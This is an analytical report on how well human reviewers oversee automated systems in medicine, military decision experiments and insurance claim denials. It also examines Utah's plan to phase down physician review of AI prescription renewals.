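Staff may also dismiss alerts because most are false. Sánchez reports an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

At those rates, 1,000 hospital stays would include about 66 with sepsis. The model would correctly alert staff to 22 of them, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms. The nurse in the earlier example, who dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex, would be right about seven times out of eight but would also dismiss all 22 correct alerts. Her novice colleague, who waits for an alert, would overlook the other 44 cases. Neither could easily discover how poor the model was, because staff see one patient at a time, and measuring the error rates requires comparing thousands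 of alerts with patients' outcomes.

### What happens when the computer is switched off

Skill loss is a decline in a person's unaided performance after working with automation. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

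A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it. It compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after, all performed by the same 19 experienced doctors. According to Sánchez, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

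The study was observational, so the fall may have other causes. If the later patients were younger, for example, they would have had fewer adenomas for the doctors to find. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations, and notes that three months of data from one country cannot show whether a decline lasts or occurs elsewhere.

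Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively without it. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas lost knowledge would require retraining. Sánchez last searched in August 2026 and found no other study that had measured the effect directly. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more and then compare their unassisted results.

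Skill loss matters for review because a reviewer needs some way to know the right answer without relying on the machine. Gitau argues that pathologists who leave routine cell classification to AI examine fewer cells closely themselves, and may gradually lose the trained eye they need to notice when the AI is wrong.

A doctor's loss of skill can be hard to see while the software is on. Suppose 100 patients have an adenoma and the software marks it in 90 of them. If the doctor finds seven of the other ten, the total is 97. If her skill declines and she finds only four, the total is still 94, which may be more than she ever found alone. A hospital that records only assisted procedures might attribute the drop from 97 to 94 to chance, although she now catches over 40% fewer of the adenomas the software misses. A doctor who has used the software since her training may never have developed the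 skill, and a before-and-after study would have no earlier unassisted performance to compare with hers.

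## Do military users judge machine advice any better?

Cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. The cadets were also much better at the task, which could account for most of the difference. There is little other evidence on military users, because most experiments with military tasks have tested students or members of the public.

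### Redirecting a missile in flight

The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. The Navy planned a version that a controller could redirect in mid-flight, for example to an enemy missile launcher that had just revealed its position by transmitting. One strike might involve 128 missiles, too many for a person to compare without help.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, divides the controller's decision into two steps. The first is to find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, which a computer can do by fixed rules. The second is to choose the best of them, and for this the controller may have information the program lacks, such as an intelligence report that another target is about to appear.

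They tested 64 engineering students to find out whether the computer should help with the second step, since the new missile had no operators yet. After 90 minutes of training, each student worked through two scenarios using a printed table of missiles and targets. The table only listed the possible missiles in one scenario, but in the other it also ranked the three candidates with shaded circles. Half the students received intelligence that the ranking had not taken into account, which made the computer's first choice wrong.

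The students decided faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate. Those given a wrong ranking made more errors than those given a correct one. Part of that difference may have come from the scenario, because the students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider.

Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their next prototype, which would find the possible missiles and let the controller choose. They cited Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who got correct advice did better than pilots who got none, but those who got wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that displays show the pilot what is happening rather than what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

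### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simpler task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft they saw belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds, in which they learned whether they were right, then ten real ones.

In most of the real rounds, an algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

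Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They argue that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

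The rates only weakly support this account, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The share of changes that were improvements is more relevant. Among participants who did badly during practice, about half of the changes made on the algorithm's advice were improvements for those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with more. However, the sample included few real experts, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

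The participants were also poor at recognising the aircraft, averaging 2.65 out of five correct in practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by taking advice, even from an adviser who is also guessing, so many of the changes may not have been over-reliance.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 of the 529 cadets they invited. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI and were more enthusiastic about its uses, but were less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

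The cadets changed their answers less often, but that could reflect stubbornness rather than better judgment. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often participants replaced a correct answer with the algorithm's wrong one. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
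| Followed the algorithm's wrong advice, all easier rounds with its advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed it, easier rounds in which it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The third row is the better measure of how people respond to wrong advice, because the second row includes rounds in which the algorithm was right and could not mislead anyone. In both rows, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

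Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI taught the cadets to judge advice better, though they say they cannot prove this. The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the cadets more often knew the answer themselves. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, and guessed right half the time, the public would have known 4 answers in 100 and guessed 48 of the other 96 correctly to score 52%. The cadets would have known 54 and guessed 23 of the other 46 correctly to score 77%.

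Now suppose the algorithm is wrong about all 100 aircraft, and people who know the answer ignore it. The public's 18 errors then come from 48 lucky guesses (38%), and the cadets' 8 errors come from 23 (36%). On these assumptions, cadets who guessed gave in to wrong advice about as often as civilians who guessed, and the cadets made fewer errors only because they guessed less.

This calculation probably favours the simpler explanation too much. Practice had no time limit, so the cadets may have done worse in the real rounds, whereas the public's accuracy could hardly have fallen. If the cadets' score fell to 65%, they would have had 35 lucky guesses and given up about 24% of them, which would be a real difference in judgement.

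Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for practice scores in their statistical model and still found a gap between the groups. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill, since a person who guesses every time has a 19% chance of getting at least four right. The same model casts doubt on AI education as the cause of the gap, because people's background in AI made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong advice once the model adjusted for whether they were cadets.

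The groups also differed in other ways. The members of the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before chatbots based on language models were common. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much since then. The first point is convincing, but three years of using chatbots could have changed how much people trust algorithms. A group of American civilian students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison.

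Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description had almost no effect on the public. The researchers count this result in the cadets' favour, and a good test record is a reason to trust a real system. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets still relied on the description. A crew that does the same depends on the quality of tests it has probably never seen.

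### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the algorithm's correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias and that the cadets were no less prone to it than the public.

These numbers are too high to be rejections. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, and the advice was right in about half, or 258. The study counts 229 rejections, which would be 89% of those rounds. But with only two possible answers, a cadet could reject correct advice only if her own first answer was wrong, and cadets were usually right. Most of the 229 were probably rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet and she kept her answer. The study therefore doesn't establish how often either group rejected advice that would have helped.

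It also could not measure omission errors, because participants had no chance to change their answer in rounds without advice.

### Simulated strikes with a random adviser

People deferred to the machine more often in two experiments where they could not check the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people from a university and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could mean the deaths of children.

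The robot said that it could be wrong. In fact its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time.

| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much as the table suggests. In the university sample, it fell by roughly nine percentage points.

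The aircraft experiments allow a rough comparison. Their advisers were also right at random, so they contradicted the participant about half the time. Assuming people rarely changed an answer the adviser confirmed, the public gave way in about 46% of disagreements and the cadets in about 28%. Both rates are lower than in the strike experiments, but this doesn't show that people become more trusting when lives are at stake, because in the strike task the evidence had disappeared from the screen and participants' initial confidence averaged only about 55%.

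Unsure participants could reasonably consider a second opinion, but they gave this one too much weight. If someone is right 72% of the time, a perfect adviser would disagree with them in only 28% of cases. A robot that disagrees in half of all cases is probably unreliable, but participants received no feedback on their accuracy, so they had little chance to work this out.

Participants who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to follow its advice. Its appearance mattered much less. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of those with a machine that only displayed text. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

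### Serving officers and longer use

Research on serving officers has mostly measured their opinions of AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. According to Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, service members' trust in working with AI depends on its technical specifications, how effective they think it is, and how it is regulated. Surveys like these can't replace a test of behaviour, because an officer who says she would trust only a well-regulated system may still accept its wrong answer at the end of a long shift.

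In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied behaviour after much longer contact with an adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and later recommended protecting civilians even though more people would die.

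After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their choice again after the second recommendation. Some cadets with a robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but overall the cadets with a robot changed their choices about as often as those with a human.

The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured the advice's influence, not the cadets' ability to catch errors. It also didn't test how the cadets responded to advice at the start of the three months, so it can't show whether working with the robot made them more or less willing to follow its advice. No group answered three times without advice, so the study can't rule out that some cadets changed their minds simply because somebody had raised a new consideration.

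### Fatigue, rank and speed

None of these experiments reproduced the conditions of a real night watch. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while an air-defence crew may watch a screen for hours before anything happens. The aircraft task limited the time for each identification, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so it is difficult to separate the effects of time pressure and reduced visibility. In the strike task, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked.

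Evidence is also lacking on how people judge advice after long experience with a reliable system. The advisers in the aircraft and strike experiments were wrong about half the time, whereas an operator on duty may be using a system that has been right for six months. To study that situation, researchers would need to give participants many hours of correct advice with an occasional error, which is expensive because each participant provides only a few useful observations.

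Researchers have paid little attention to rank. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* examines the rank of the artificial teammate, not that of its user, and its 32 participants were volunteers recruited through a Facebook advertisement. A lieutenant may find it much harder to reject a recommendation that her colonel has already accepted. The cadets at West Point answered alone, so their answers cannot show whether this happens.

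Kahn and colleagues add that standing orders could cause the same errors as automation bias. If a procedure requires operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a well-trained officer may follow advice she would otherwise have rejected.

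## Did health insurers' staff review what the algorithms recommended?

Doctors at the US insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches without opening the patients' files, according to company documents and former employees. At naviHealth, a company that manages care for insurers, staff reportedly had to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of an algorithm's prediction. Both companies dispute these accounts, and no court has ruled on whether software was in effect making the decisions. At both companies, a doctor could still formally reject what the computer proposed, but the reports are mostly about how managers made this difficult.

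### How nH Predict entered a coverage decision

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer provides the benefits and decides whether a patient qualifies for them. Some patients need weeks of post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of it in a nursing home.

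naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT describe how it works in an investigation that appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The algorithm takes details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and finds similar people in a database of 6 million patients. It then produces a six-page report that includes an estimated length of stay and a discharge date.

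Some of the earlier patients in the algorithm's data left for reasons other than recovery. Futurism reports that Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If insurers stopped paying for some of the earlier patients too soon, the algorithm would learn from their short stays and predict shorter stays for later patients.

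UnitedHealth Group, which bought naviHealth in 2020, describes the process in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the company, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the prediction to plan the patient's discharge and to help schedule reviews of whether the patient still needs care. The coordinator can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a doctor who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. On this account, the prediction influences when a patient's need for care is reviewed, but not the outcome of the review.

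In at least one case, a naviHealth doctor cited the prediction. nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Two days before her insurer refused further payment, a medical director referred to that figure in asserting that she had recovered enough to leave. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". But this was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer. Her case shows that the prediction could be part of a doctor's reasoning, but it doesn't show how often this happened at UnitedHealth.

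Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare patient, had broken her leg, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, and the insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date. The timing suggests that the prediction influenced the decision, although an outside reviewer also agreed with the insurer. A judge eventually ordered the insurer to pay the full bill, which had reached almost $40,000.

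### A target of one per cent

The evidence about staff targets comes from STAT's reporting on internal documents and employees. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within less than 1%. Futurism dates the first target to 2022 and the second to 2023. Employees who did not comply risked losing their jobs, according to *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards.

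For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. But STAT's entry calls the target "overall", which suggests a total or average across many patients. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, for a total of 340 days. With a margin of 3%, she can keep one patient for ten extra days. With a margin of 1%, she has only 3.4 extra days, so she would have to send other patients home earlier than predicted to give one patient ten.

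An employee with 20 patients would probably miss the target even if the predictions were right on average. If individual stays typically differ from the prediction by about eight days, the average for 20 patients will fall within 1% of the predicted average only about one time in 13. Across 10,000 patients, most of those differences cancel out, and a good algorithm would usually meet the target without any pressure on staff. A 1% margin could be a reasonable way to check the algorithm across the whole company. Applied to one employee, it counts ordinary differences between patients as that employee's mistakes, and the reported threat of dismissal suggests that naviHealth used it this way.

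naviHealth has said that its length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only", KFF Health News reports. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, called the tool a guide for families and care providers and said that the lawsuit over it has no merit, according to Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Neither statement answers the report about targets, because managers can turn an estimate into a rule by judging staff against it.

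### What the appeals can show

Insurers reverse nearly all the nursing-home denials that patients appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report from the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 organisations reviewed denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. The reversal rate was 97% for denials that naviHealth had issued. UnitedHealth's rate was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

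Patients appealed 180 of every 1,000 refusals and won 171 of those appeals. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore range from about 17%, if all 820 unappealed refusals were correct, to about 99%, if none were. It is probably below the 95% rate at which appeals succeeded, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Some refusals may also have been reversed because of information that the first reviewer never received.

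These figures don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict. They concern admission, not length of stay, and UnitedHealth says that coordinators have not used the algorithm in admission reviews since May 2023. If that is true, naviHealth's reviewers, working without the algorithm, made many decisions that were later overturned on appeal.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, a figure with the same weakness. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the insurer, explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which is far too few to show how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. OPB gives the same appeal rate for more than 49 million denials by insurers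 in 2021, so the low rate may not be specific to naviHealth.

### Cigna's batches

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses, rather than predictions. ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, reported that software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the procedure and flagged any mismatch for denial. The flagged claims went to a Cigna doctor, who signed the denials electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one former Cigna doctor said.

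ProPublica reports from Cigna documents that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It doesn't show how the average was calculated, which implies about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. A Cigna spreadsheet also suggests that reviews were brief. It lists 121,000 denials by one doctor in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each.

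The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor checking the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims without question. Before adding a nerve test to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. By the former executives' figure, reviewing each of those claims individually would have cost more than the expected savings.

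One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no previous deficiency. An outside doctor ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to pay for certain routine screenings faster by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that nobody went without care because it reviewed the claims after treatment. The list could speed up denials as well as approvals, so its stated purpose doesn't show whether doctors examined the claims they rejected. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, did not claim that a doctor reviewed the denials. He defended PxDx as a cheap way to identify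 claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list is good, a doctor who reads the file will seldom change the result, but she could catch cases where the diagnosis code omits the reason for the test.

### What happens to a reviewer who disagrees

An insurer's doctor who suspects that one denial in a batch of 50 is wrong has to open the file to check. In early 2022, Cigna allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision made before treatment on whether to cover it, according to internal dashboards described in a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP. A doctor signing 50 denials every ten seconds could have signed 1,200 in that time. At four minutes each, the 121,000 denials in the spreadsheet would have taken about 8,000 hours, or two months' work for 25 doctors.

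Taking longer over a case can lower a reviewer's performance scores. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*, former medical director Debbie Day said that speed helped determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. At naviHealth, a coordinator could approve a longer stay alone but needed a doctor to refuse one, which should have favoured patients. But the reported target gave coordinators a reason not to approve longer stays, because it counted them as misses even if the patient needed them.

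An employee's objection may also have no effect. When naviHealth employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

If she signs anyway and is wrong, she will probably never find out. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 200 wrong denials would lead to ten appeals, and those may go to another doctor, as the vitamin D case did. Her managers could easily take so few appeals as a sign that the denials were correct.

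### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case now depends on whether they did.

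The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March left that question undecided. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether nH Predict was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and records of how the company evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show whether the 1% target applied to individuals. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The algorithm, naviHealth's other practices, or both could have caused the increase.

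On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026), which generally holds that courts should not second-guess prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs claim that customers paid too much for insurance that did not deliver what it promised.

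The California lawsuit against Cigna dates from July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd has since ruled that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Two plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) listed a trial date of 30 November 2027 and a parallel case in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people.

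### What the new rules ask of a reviewer

Medicare and several states now require more than a doctor's signature. A Medicare rule that took effect for 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or another professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds. Medicare guidance from February 2024 allows an insurer to use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but the insurer must reassess the patient before ending coverage and may not rely on the prediction alone. The reassessment requirement does not directly address staff targets, so a company could reassess every patient and still reward employees whose conclusions match the prediction.

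California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is the most explicit about independence. It requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

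These rules address information and, in Arizona, independence, but none sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per doctor. The state laws also don't cover many patients like those in the two lawsuits, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage and for the many employer health plans that pay claims from the employer's own money.

Traditional Medicare, which rarely requires prior authorisation, has begun testing AI tools for it on a limited set of services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), started in six states in January 2026. It covers treatments that officials consider prone to overuse, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Technology companies screen the requests, and a licensed clinician must make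 any decision to refuse one. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money it saves when they refuse requests, adjusted for quality measures. Even a licensed clinician with the full medical record may therefore work for a company that earns less when she approves a request.

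## What happens when medical review is planned to end in stages?

Utah has approved a plan to reduce doctors' review of an AI system that renews prescriptions. Doctors would first approve each renewal, then check renewals after the system had sent them, and finally check only a sample. In July 2026 they were still reviewing every renewal before it was sent. Doctors from the company behind the system have usually agreed with it, but their agreement is weak evidence of how often its renewals would harm patients, because they judged each case on the information the system had gathered.

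The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), Utah's commerce department called the programme the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

### From approval to spot checks

A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of 192 eligible drugs included many for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression,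 and excluded controlled substances. The software passes complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient can ask for one at any point.

The stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft":

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
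- For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The system is advisory in the first stage. In the second, it acts and then informs a person, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A doctor who finds a mistake then can still contact the patient, but the patient may already have taken the pills. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor, so one human check remains before the patient gets the drug. Feedback is much slower than with an insulin pump, since Doctronic may hear nothing about a 90-day renewal until the patient asks for the next one.

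Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that the first stage would end after 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule. Each group of medications now advances separately, only after 250 prescriptions in that group and approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

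The change matters most for less common, riskier drugs. The original list included five drugs that prevent blood clots, and most of these drugs can cause serious bleeding. Under the signed rule, all five could have moved to the second stage after doctors had reviewed only a handful of their renewals.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing thresholds. In the state's later agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the rate of doctors' agreement with the software to exceed 98% on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000.

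### What the first reviewers agreed with

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table shows these figures per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
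| Renew | Agreed (91%) | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed (69%) | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought it overcautious (31%) | 87 |

A disagreement could mean only that the doctor wanted a recent laboratory result, so the 65 disagreements were not necessarily mistakes. A second doctor reviewed those cases and often saw no need for the extra information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

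That second look could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the objections. Suppose a second doctor had read every recommended renewal and also objected to 9%, with both doctors objecting to the same 3%. At least one doctor would then have objected to 15%, leaving 85% that both approved.

In a set of slides, *Healthcare AI*, the state told its medical board that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with each other. This suggests that the software decides much as these doctors do, but it doesn't show that their decisions are right, because the doctors and the software can all miss the same thing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a full health record may contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a recent pregnancy that a pharmacy record lacks. If a patient's kidneys have begun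 to fail and she doesn't know or doesn't mention it, the software may recommend renewing her prescription and the doctor may agree.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which can expand more cheaply once they stop checking every case. There is no evidence that they were lenient, and the state has begun an independent review. If they saw the software's recommendation before forming their own view, they may sometimes have agreed because they deferred to it, as pathologists and radiologists did in the experiments.

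About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where doctors disagreed as minor to moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deceiving the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

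### How much can 250 clean reviews prove?

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not turn up in 250 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^250. At p = 1.2% that chance is about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the reviews rule out only rates above 1.2%. Statisticians call the short cut the rule of three:

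highest plausible rate = 3 / number of cases without an error

After 1,250 clean cases, the limit falls from 1.2% to 0.24%. If the system handled 100,000 renewals a year, those limits would correspond to 1,200 and 240 serious errors a year. The true number could be far lower, but the reviews alone could not show that.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only some, the limit has to be divided by the share they notice.

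| Serious errors that reviewers notice | Limit after 250 clean cases | Limit after 1,250 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Half | 2.4% | 0.48% |
| One in five | 6% | 1.2% |

A reviewer who notices one error in five must review 1,250 cases without finding an error to establish the same upper limit on the error rate that a perfect reviewer could establish with 250. Reviews that find no errors cannot establish any limit for errors that no reviewer can see, such as the undisclosed kidney disease.

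The rule also holds only if later cases resemble the reviewed ones. If only ten of the first 250 patients took an anti-clotting drug, and reviewers found no serious errors in those ten cases, the serious error rate for those drugs could still plausibly be as high as about 26%. (With so few cases, the exact formula gives a lower figure than the rule of three.) Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group largely solves this problem, although a rare drug within a group can still go untested.

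Changes to the software cause a similar difficulty. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. Doctors had judged these cases, 87 of every 1,000 requests, safe to approve, and approving them all would raise the program's approval rate from 72% to 81%. But a less cautious program might also approve some of the 193 requests per 1,000 that did need a doctor. Clean results from the old version would provide little evidence about that risk.

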